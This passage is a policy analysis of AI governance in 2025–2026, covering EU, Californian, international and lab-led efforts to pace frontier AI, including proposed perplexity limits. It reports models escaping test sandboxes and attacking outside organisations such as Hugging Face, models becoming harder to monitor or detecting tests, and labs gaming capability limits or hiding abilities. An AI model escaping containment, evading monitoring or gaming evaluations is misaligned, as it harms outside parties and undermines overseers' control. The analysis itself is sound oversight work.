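These rules raise the chance of detection, *p*, because a regulator now reads information that companies used to keep private. They do much less to slow a race, because each company still proposes its own limit on acceptable risk and the code does not require competitors to stop at the same point or time. The proposals for common limits that labs made in the second half of 2026 go further in that respect.

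The Commission's list of August 2025 had 26 signatories, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French lab Mistral. No Chinese lab was on the list. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The code is voluntary, but the Act also binds companies that don't sign, so Meta still has to carry out the same four duties and persuade the AI Office that its own methods are good enough.

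### The first months of enforcement

The duties applied from August 2025, but for a year the AI Office could only ask for cooperation. This limit mattered in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos alarmed governments with its hacking abilities. OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model. Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a Commission spokesman replied that the Commission would ensure it had access to Mythos, if it needed it, once its powers began in August.

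Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, examine models, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). The powers apply wherever a company has its headquarters, and the Commission can fine a company merely for refusing an information request, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

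The European Commission says it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with companies and to use its formal powers only if those dialogues fail. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for companies whose models pose systemic risk, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

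In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during tests and attacked three outside organisations. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In November the Commission followed up by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

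Bloomberg reported in early December that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. The European Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It had not fined either company.

A case might fail because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both escapes happened during tests. Some lawyers think this puts the escapes outside the AI Office's powers. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission could also point out that the exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions". The companies could truthfully answer that they never meant to test anything in the real world.

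The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, considers the existing rules adequate for rogue agents. That seems optimistic while the exemption remains untested. If the lawyers are right, the Act is weakest for models that a lab keeps to itself and uses to develop its next ones, which are the models that matter most to a race to AGI.

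Staffing also limits the Office. A few months before enforcement began, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. They supervise several of the world's richest companies. In November three policy organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders about the problem. They pointed out, in a letter Uuk summarises, that the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. IAEA inspectors, by comparison, can weigh plutonium themselves. The signatories asked the EU to build the capacity to check companies' declarations, including figures for computing power and test results.

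The EU has amended the Act once, through a package called the AI Omnibus. It delayed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as sorting job applicants, until December 2027, or until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It did not change the timetable for the duties on frontier models.

### California's version

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, imposes similar duties. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, and places most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report when they release a model, and tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. SB 53 is stronger than the European law on one point, since developers must also send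 the state summaries of the catastrophic risks of using models internally. But it counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if someone dies or is injured, so the Hugging Face hack would probably not have qualified on that ground. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is too small to matter much to a frontier lab. The law covers most leading American labs, but it would be hard to enforce against a Chinese lab with no business in California. Congress could also override it, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a federal law.

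### The Council of Europe's convention

The EU and California can make law only for their own territory. The first binding international treaty on AI came from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The first signatories included the United States, Britain, Israel and the EU (Eunews, 2024).

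The convention is about human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A government that joins must make sure AI systems are consistent with principles such as privacy, equality, transparency and reliability throughout their life cycle. People whose rights an AI system has seriously affected must be able to find out about it and complain. The government must also have a process for assessing risks, and it must consider banning uses that are incompatible with human rights. The convention sets no compute threshold or limit on capabilities, so a country could comply fully while its companies raced to build superintelligence.

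Governments disagreed during the negotiations about whether the treaty should cover companies, and they compromised. Every member must apply the convention's rules to its public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, each member declares whether it will apply the same rules or take "other appropriate measures" that serve the treaty's purpose. Ukraine chose other measures when it signed in May 2025, according to the Dutch government's Treaty Database. The EU filed its own declaration on private companies when it ratified. It can cite the AI Act, but a government with no such law could promise something much weaker.

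Members need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international law. The convention excludes national defence completely. It also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights or democracy. A test that ended with an agent breaking into another organisation's computers might meet that condition, so this exemption is somewhat narrower for the labs than the AI Act's.

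Albania became the 21st signatory to the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Ratification, which commits a signatory to the obligations, has been slow. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026, after the European Parliament approved the convention by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, have ratified it (Council of Europe, 2026). The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. The convention was not yet in force in mid-2026, and its entry in the Treaty Database, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, gave no date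 of entry into force even for the EU.

Even in force, the convention would have no inspectors and no penalties. Each member would name a national body to supervise compliance and would report to a conference of the parties. The convention could impose requirements on an American lab only if the United States ratified it and carried it out through new or existing national laws, or if the lab did business in a member country whose laws covered the lab. China has not signed, so the convention could affect a Chinese lab only through its business in member countries.

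### The United Nations and the Manchester Compact

In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly, which includes both China and the United States, created two bodies on AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who summarise the evidence on risks and benefits in an annual report. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments and others, with the first planned for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Both bodies cover only non-military AI, and neither can require AI labs to hand over documents. The General Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

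The panel might still help if American and Chinese officials came to share its view of how likely a catastrophe is. The race could then look more like a trust dilemma, in which each side holds back as long as it expects the other to do the same. Reaching that shared view would take years of reports that both governments believed, and one of them has already objected to the panel.

Britain wants governments to agree on something more specific. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that he would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety while Britain holds the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. He proposed four guardrails, as set out in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

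- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents to governments and the public.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI is built for public benefit and kept away from people who would misuse it.

The European code already includes incident reports and independent checks. The new element is the emphasis on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Burnham said the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point". The letter that prompted his warning, from Britain's AI Security Institute, is more cautious. In the passage he read out, transcribed in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the institute finds evidence that AI is speeding up the development of new models, but calls it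 "highly uncertain" how far this will go.

The institute was due to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami that December. G20 leaders could agree the compact at their summit in Manchester, which is on 27 and 28 November 2027 according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026).

So far the compact has no binding requirements. Burnham has asked the labs to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with testing. G20 leaders normally issue political statements by consensus, so either Washington or Beijing could block the text, and neither would be legally bound by it. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies among the obstacles. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises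 international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain has put international agreement ahead of its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home. Waiting for common standards is understandable, but it leaves Britain, the compact's sponsor, with no statute of its own to carry them out.

| | Who is bound | Who checks | What happens to a violator | What it leans on |
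|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Seoul commitments** | Companies that signed | The companies themselves | Criticism | The labs' goodwill |
| **EU AI Act and code** | Companies that offer models in the EU | The AI Office, largely from the labs' own reports | Fines or removal from the market | The labs' safety frameworks; American tolerance |
| **SB 53** | Large frontier developers | State officials and whistleblowers | Up to $1 million per violation | The labs' frameworks; Congress leaving the law alone |
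| **Council of Europe convention** | States that ratify | National bodies | No penalty under the treaty | National law |
| **UN panel and dialogue** | Nobody | Nobody | Nothing | Governments' willingness to listen |
| **Manchester Compact** | Undecided | Independent experts, if governments agree | Undecided | American and Chinese consent |

### How far the European market reaches

Most of this law comes from places that are not leading AI development. The strongest labs are American and Chinese, and only California is home to several of them. The AI Act also exempts systems built only for military, defence or national security purposes. A critic can reasonably say that Europe's rules leave out the people most likely to build AGI dangerously.

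Defenders of the Act reply that foreign companies want European customers. The EU has about 450 million people, and a company that sells to them has to follow EU rules. If a separate version for Europe costs more than following those rules everywhere, the company will follow them everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called this the "Brussels effect".

This argument partly applies to frontier models. A lab trains one large model and sells it around the world, so a test for bioweapons risk protects people outside Europe as well as in it. The lab also cannot easily secure only Europe's copy of the model against theft. The record so far gives the argument some support: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and OpenAI and Anthropic answered the Commission's questions. But paperwork is easy for companies of that size, and none of them is yet known to have delayed a valuable model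 worldwide because the AI Office objected.

A lab can vary release dates by region much more easily than it can vary training. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU a model that could interpret images, citing uncertainty about regulation, and released it elsewhere. A lab could also keep its best model for its own researchers. The Act's preamble suggests that a model used purely internally is generally not on the market if it is not essential to a product and does not affect people's rights. Withholding a model from the EU for a few months loses the lab some European sales but does not slow its research.

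A Chinese lab that earns little in Europe has even less to lose. The Act applies to it when it offers an app or a model there, and European authorities can block the service, as Italy's privacy regulator did with DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025. A lab that sells only in China is out of their reach. If a Chinese lab publishes a model's weights, the files needed to run it, the Commission can order the lab to withdraw them but cannot retrieve copies already downloaded.

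The size of the penalties also limits what Europe can deter. Suppose that breaking the rules would bring a lab a gain worth 20% of a year's turnover, that the AI Office has a 50% chance of finding out, and that the lab earns a quarter of its revenue in the EU. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover, so the expected loss from the fine is only 1.5%. Adding a year's exclusion from the EU market raises the expected loss to 0.5 × (3% + 25%), or 14%, which is still less than the gain. A two-year exclusion raises it to 26.5%, which would deter the lab. These figures are only illustrative, but fines of this size plainly cannot deter a company that expects AGI to be worth many times its present revenue, so deterrence has to come mainly from the threat of exclusion.

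These rules do not cover military projects. If the American or Chinese government built AGI in a defence laboratory, the Commission would have no product to withdraw from the market. A company that sold the same model to the public and to an army would have to follow the Act for the public version. The EU would then learn something about what the army might be using, but it could not control how the army used it.

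Removing a leading American model would also affect relations with the United States. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules, in his view, discriminated against American technology companies. European leaders hope for an easier time after the Democrats' victory in the November 2026 congressional elections, but Trump still runs trade policy. According to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report, the EU has renewed its push for a global AI pact, though Commission president Ursula von der Leyen expects that working with Congress will take time.

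The Commission's heaviest penalty, removing a model from the European market, would also take the model away from European companies and public services. As they rely more on frontier AI, imposing the penalty would harm Europe more, and a lab that knows this has less reason to fear the penalty.

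## The AI companies' common limits, July to December 2026

European law does not hold competing labs to a common limit on risk. In the second half of 2026, people at the leading labs began asking for one. By early December, several labs had endorsed the idea and two had published data that might help define a limit, but the labs had not agreed on one.

### The employees' statement

In June, OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist, Altman and Pachocki (2026), called for an international organisation that could coordinate leading AI projects and slow frontier development when necessary. In the same post, *Built for broad benefit*, they named an automated AI researcher as one of the company's three main goals. They thought AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028.

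A month later, employees of several labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures in July, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, and later 1,386. The signatories warned that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They thought the world might need more time, but that competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development.

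The signatories asked for the option of slowing down, but signing did not commit them to using it. The request matters mainly because it was signed by people with a large say in how fast their companies move, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind.

Some signatories added personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally, a prisoner's dilemma. John Schulman, chief scientist of the lab Thinking Machines, signed because the statement would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. He also wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, was more guarded. He thought pacing would work only if it was international and that a bad version could make things worse.

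### Endorsements from four labs

On Saturday 12 September, leaders of four rival labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). At 10 a.m. US Eastern time, Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier", warning that rogue AI agents might take over the entire internet, perhaps in as little as six months. An hour later Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), who had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the direction but said the details needed work.

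*Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) describes the three steps of Amodei's plan. Labs would admit outside evaluators, labs in democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to bring in authoritarian governments. A lab could act immediately and alone only on the promise to admit evaluators.

David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they did not, their campaign was an election-season ploy or a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from competitors. Berkowitz also suggests that the labs may have been acting partly out of self-interest. Members of Congress were looking for ways to crack down on AI before the November elections, and the labs may have wanted to influence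 what Congress did.

These suspicions are reasonable, because endorsing an essay requires little sacrifice. But if the race is a trust dilemma, public statements can still help by making each lab more confident that the others will hold back. They would help more if the labs also gave something up. Altman removed one excuse for delay when he said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

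OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also held talks, but these had not produced a common limit by early December. An antitrust suit, *Buist v. Anthropic*, challenges the idea of a coordinated slowdown. The clearest public evidence of how much the labs disagree is an exchange of posts between OpenAI's and Anthropic's chief scientists about how to measure progress.

### Pauses and a White House accord

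OpenAI has paused some of its work twice. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, 2026). It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment where it was being trained, and gained limited internet access.

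*Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the changes OpenAI made. OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". The pause is better evidence of restraint than a social media post. But OpenAI paused after its own containment had failed, when a careful company would have had reason to stop regardless of what its rivals did. A common limit would have to stop labs whose systems seemed to be working well, which would be harder.

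Anthropic also acted alone. On 30 November Amodei said the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones, as Landymore reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026).

On 29 September, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on what the administration calls "super intelligence", its term for AI in general. The accord is the labs' most formal joint commitment so far. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists internal controls, audits and board oversight among the accord's terms. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, with internal and external audits, and reports that the White House was considering making the framework binding.

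Trump had pushed back against a slowdown, and the accord does not require one. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That seems a fair description of who enforces the accord, although external audits could become more than self-policing if the auditors saw enough.

### Evaluators inside the labs

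In his essay, Amodei promised independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" with offices, access badges and company laptops. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally. Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same.

Outside groups had usually tested a model only when it was finished, shortly before release. Apollo Research, a safety organisation that studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is inadequate. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, months before its release. A misaligned model might, for example, try to corrupt the training of its successor. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every copy of the model, and an outsider testing the finished product cannot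 observe those. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently.

Apollo adds that tests of a finished model could not have caught the July incident in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. This is a strong argument for access, though Apollo has an interest in making it because it hopes to do the evaluating. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo proposes that developers state specific safety claims, which evaluators would test and report on publicly. It warns that this may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings.

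On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups. The agreement with Apollo, described in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), places six people inside OpenAI for four months. They are investigating whether training rewards models for subverting human control, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Another group, Transluce, will assess how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks during a six-week pilot on the company's premises, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

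*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of groups but argues that the pilots fall short of what Altman promised. Apollo's access has a defined scope, whereas an employee-like evaluator could presumably investigate any problem it found. OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge of 12 September. Mowshowitz reads this as a possible retreat to a weaker commitment, though he hopes the pilots will lead to fuller access.

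EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by 4 December Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Apollo might therefore be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would catch them if they did. But Apollo had insisted on the right to explain publicly the conditions and limitations of its work. That right has already proved useful, because outsiders now know that a reassuring or inconclusive report from the pilot might reflect what Apollo could not examine.

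The arrangement resembles the American nuclear industry's peer reviews, but no insurer or regulator backs it. OpenAI decides how much its evaluators see, and no one outside the company can overrule it.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

On 30 November, Altman and Brockman set out OpenAI's most ambitious proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that AI should maximise human empowerment, and that this goal gives people reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment.

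They propose two principles. One is "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes compared with people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. The other is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

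As Constantin points out, Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, dismisses the proposal in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. His criticism is too harsh if the labs later choose a number for the limit. Until they do, a company could endorse both principles without changing its plans.

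The suggested metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Altman and Brockman call it their "closest approximation of model IQ". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued for it eight days earlier.

### How perplexity works

A language model predicts text one token at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose that a passage has *N* tokens and that *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on are the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually appeared. Then

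log-perplexity = −(ln *q*₁ + ln *q*₂ + … + ln *q*ₙ) / *N*,

where *n* = *N*. Perplexity is *e* raised to that power. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a log-perplexity of 0 and a perplexity of 1. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as someone guessing a coin toss.

The table shows three invented models reading the same four-token passage.

| Probability given to the correct token | Model A | Model B | Model C |
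|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Token 2 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Token 3 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Token 4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| **Perplexity** | 2.50 | 2.24 | 2.02 |
| **Log-perplexity** | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

For model B, the four probabilities multiply to 0.04. The fourth root of 1/0.04 is 2.24, and its natural logarithm is 0.80. Researchers also call the log-perplexity "loss", or "pretraining loss" when they measure it after pretraining. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text.

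Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that AI developers are mostly harnessing the intelligence that comes from this one process, so progress in prediction is the key to understanding progress in AI. He puts GPT-4, from 2023, at about 0.91 and current models below 0.8, and points to a further window at about 0.68 to 0.70. These must be log-perplexities, since perplexity cannot fall below 1. A fall of 0.1 can accompany a large change in what a model can do, because the scale is logarithmic and the averages cover a lot of easy text.

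The figures also show that pretraining has sped up. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. A limit within Pachocki's further window might therefore start to constrain the companies fairly soon.

Perplexity has a clear advantage over the compute thresholds in European and Californian law because it measures the result of pretraining, and so captures improvements that let developers achieve more with the same amount of computation. A METR employee, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), makes this point but doubts that perplexity is exactly the right metric. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, calls it a natural metric to track and limit in many possible schemes for pacing AI.

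Pachocki acknowledged four difficulties, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) list in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*:

- **Labs' scores are hard to compare.** They use different test data and divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 200. If one splits the passage into 250 tokens, its loss per token is 0.8. If the other splits it into 200 longer tokens, its loss is 1.0.
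- **A score does not say what a model can do.** Nobody can read off from 0.75 whether a model can help to make a bioweapon.
- **Perplexity misses advances outside pretraining**, including most of what reinforcement learning adds.
- **Nobody knows the floor.** Some text is inherently unpredictable, so loss cannot fall to zero, but it is unclear how much further it can fall.

Larsen and colleagues at the forecasting group AI Futures Project think comparison is manageable, because a third party could build a shared test set for the labs. Dividing total loss by characters rather than tokens would also remove much of the distortion that arises because labs split text into tokens differently. But OpenAI's figures come from a small body of unseen text, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of its curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out.

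### Anthropic's reply

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve. Each lab gave its competitors information about its progress, which is perhaps the most concrete act of cooperation in the episode. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan welcomes Pachocki's idea and wants to collaborate on shared measures, but gives three reasons why loss alone would be a poor limit.

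He mainly objects that loss misses much of what makes a model capable. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese report on his post, gives the figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's composite measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, against o3's 149. A loss limit would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

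OpenAI's history supports Kaplan's point. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in pretraining loss. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress over that period therefore came from later stages of training. A limit set in 2023 slightly below GPT-4's loss would have restrained very little of that progress.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tries to estimate how much a cap would slow progress. Open-weight models are convenient for this because anyone can download them and measure their perplexity without the developer's help. Ivanov compares reasoning models built on base models with the same perplexity. Their scores on a general capability index rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the best models gained 10 points in a year, models held at a fixed perplexity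 would gain about 5.

On that estimate, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the closed labs, particularly if a cap led them to put all their effort into the later stages of training. Larsen and colleagues think existing pretrained models might already be good enough for later training to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could build still more capable systems despite the cap. Preventing recursive self-improvement would therefore require other limits as well as a perplexity limit.

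Kaplan's second objection is that labs could game the limit, because a change in training can make the reported loss worse without making the model weaker. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a company trains a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model gives zero probability to any token containing a Z, so a single such token in the test text makes its perplexity infinite. Anyone would notice that trick, but auditors might have to read the training code and data to find subtler ones. They might also need to train the model further to bring out abilities its developer had hidden.

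The perplexity limit therefore depends on the promise about evaluators, because a published score proves little unless an independent evaluator can see how the lab produced it. The dispute over Apollo's access suggests that OpenAI is not yet ready to show evaluators everything they might need.

Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining would push labs towards reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, which are practice tasks that reward a model, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. If a task accidentally rewards cheating, more training on it can teach a model to cheat. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) takes up this concern and argues that how much of the work of building new models is done by AI, and how well people can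 monitor those models, deserve at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance.

Besides loss, Kaplan wants labs to track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Pachocki also proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", so the disagreement with OpenAI is smaller than it may appear. Both want labs to stop at a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI catches up. The labs still have to choose the measurements, and the ones Kaplan would add are harder to define than loss and may be just as easy to game.

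A cap that worked would create a further problem, because researchers would keep finding better training methods that they couldn't use in larger or better models. Larsen and colleagues call this accumulated, unused progress an overhang. A thief could use it to catch up, and it would make breakout easier for a lab that abandoned the agreement. Larsen and colleagues would therefore prefer to limit research on pretraining methods as well, but they still support a perplexity cap, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance. They argue that the delay would be valuable in itself and that labs could gradually improve a flawed standard once they had one.

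### Coordinating a disclosure

Anthropic and OpenAI acted together on one dangerous result. On 5 December they announced, in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), that unreleased models at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

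Governments had already begun to act. On 2 December the US National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up the same switch. After a briefing from the United States, Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

Here two competing labs held back similar information and governments used the time to prepare defences, without a treaty or a new law. But the labs' incentives to cooperate were much stronger than they would be in a slowdown. Computer security researchers have a long tradition of telling the people who can fix a flaw before telling the public, so everyone knew roughly what to do. The labs lost some scientific prestige by withholding the methods, but no customers, and neither had to stop training the models that made the discovery.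 The episode shows that labs can cooperate over what a model has found, but they would have to give up much more to slow the development of the next model.

### Who would be held to the limits

The different commitments leave most of the checking and nearly all of the enforcement to the labs.

| | Who is bound | Who checks | What happens to a violator | What it leans on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **September endorsements** | Nobody | Nobody | Criticism | The labs' goodwill |
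| **White House accord** | Six companies, voluntarily | Internal and external auditors; company boards | Criticism, unless the accord becomes law | The White House's interest in enforcing it |
| **OpenAI's evaluator pilots** | OpenAI, by contract | Four outside groups | Evaluators can disclose limits on their work | OpenAI's willingness to give access |
| **Proposed perplexity limits** | Labs that adopt them | Undecided | Undecided | Outside auditors; competition law |
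| **Cryptography disclosure** | Anthropic and OpenAI, by choice | American and British agencies | No stated penalty | Governments' ability to improve defences |

OpenAI's proposal would let a lab pass a threshold after showing that its safeguards were sufficient, so much depends on how convincingly a lab can show this. METR tested one such attempt in October, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

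METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested. This finding covers only one company, and Anthropic deserves credit for letting METR publish it. But if a model's limited ability is the main reason to think it safe, the case for safety weakens as the model improves. Anthropic would not be ready to pass a threshold under a strict reading of OpenAI's principle, though a loose reading would allow almost any company to proceed.

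The limits would also not apply to labs that never agreed to them. Berkowitz observed in September that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart. Amodei accepts that American labs can't slow down for longer than their lead without letting projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party pull ahead.

That lead may be short. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December. The research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). If the overall lead is three months, a pause as long as OpenAI's in September would use up about an eighth of it, and a six-week delay like Anthropic's would use up nearly half.

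This probably overstates how much of their lead the American labs would lose by pausing. A lab that postpones pretraining can keep improving its existing models, and the American labs have stronger, unreleased models. Some of the followers' progress may come from studying the leaders' models, in which case the followers would slow down somewhat too. Even so, the figures suggest that American labs could safely slow down for months, but not years, unless Chinese labs joined them.

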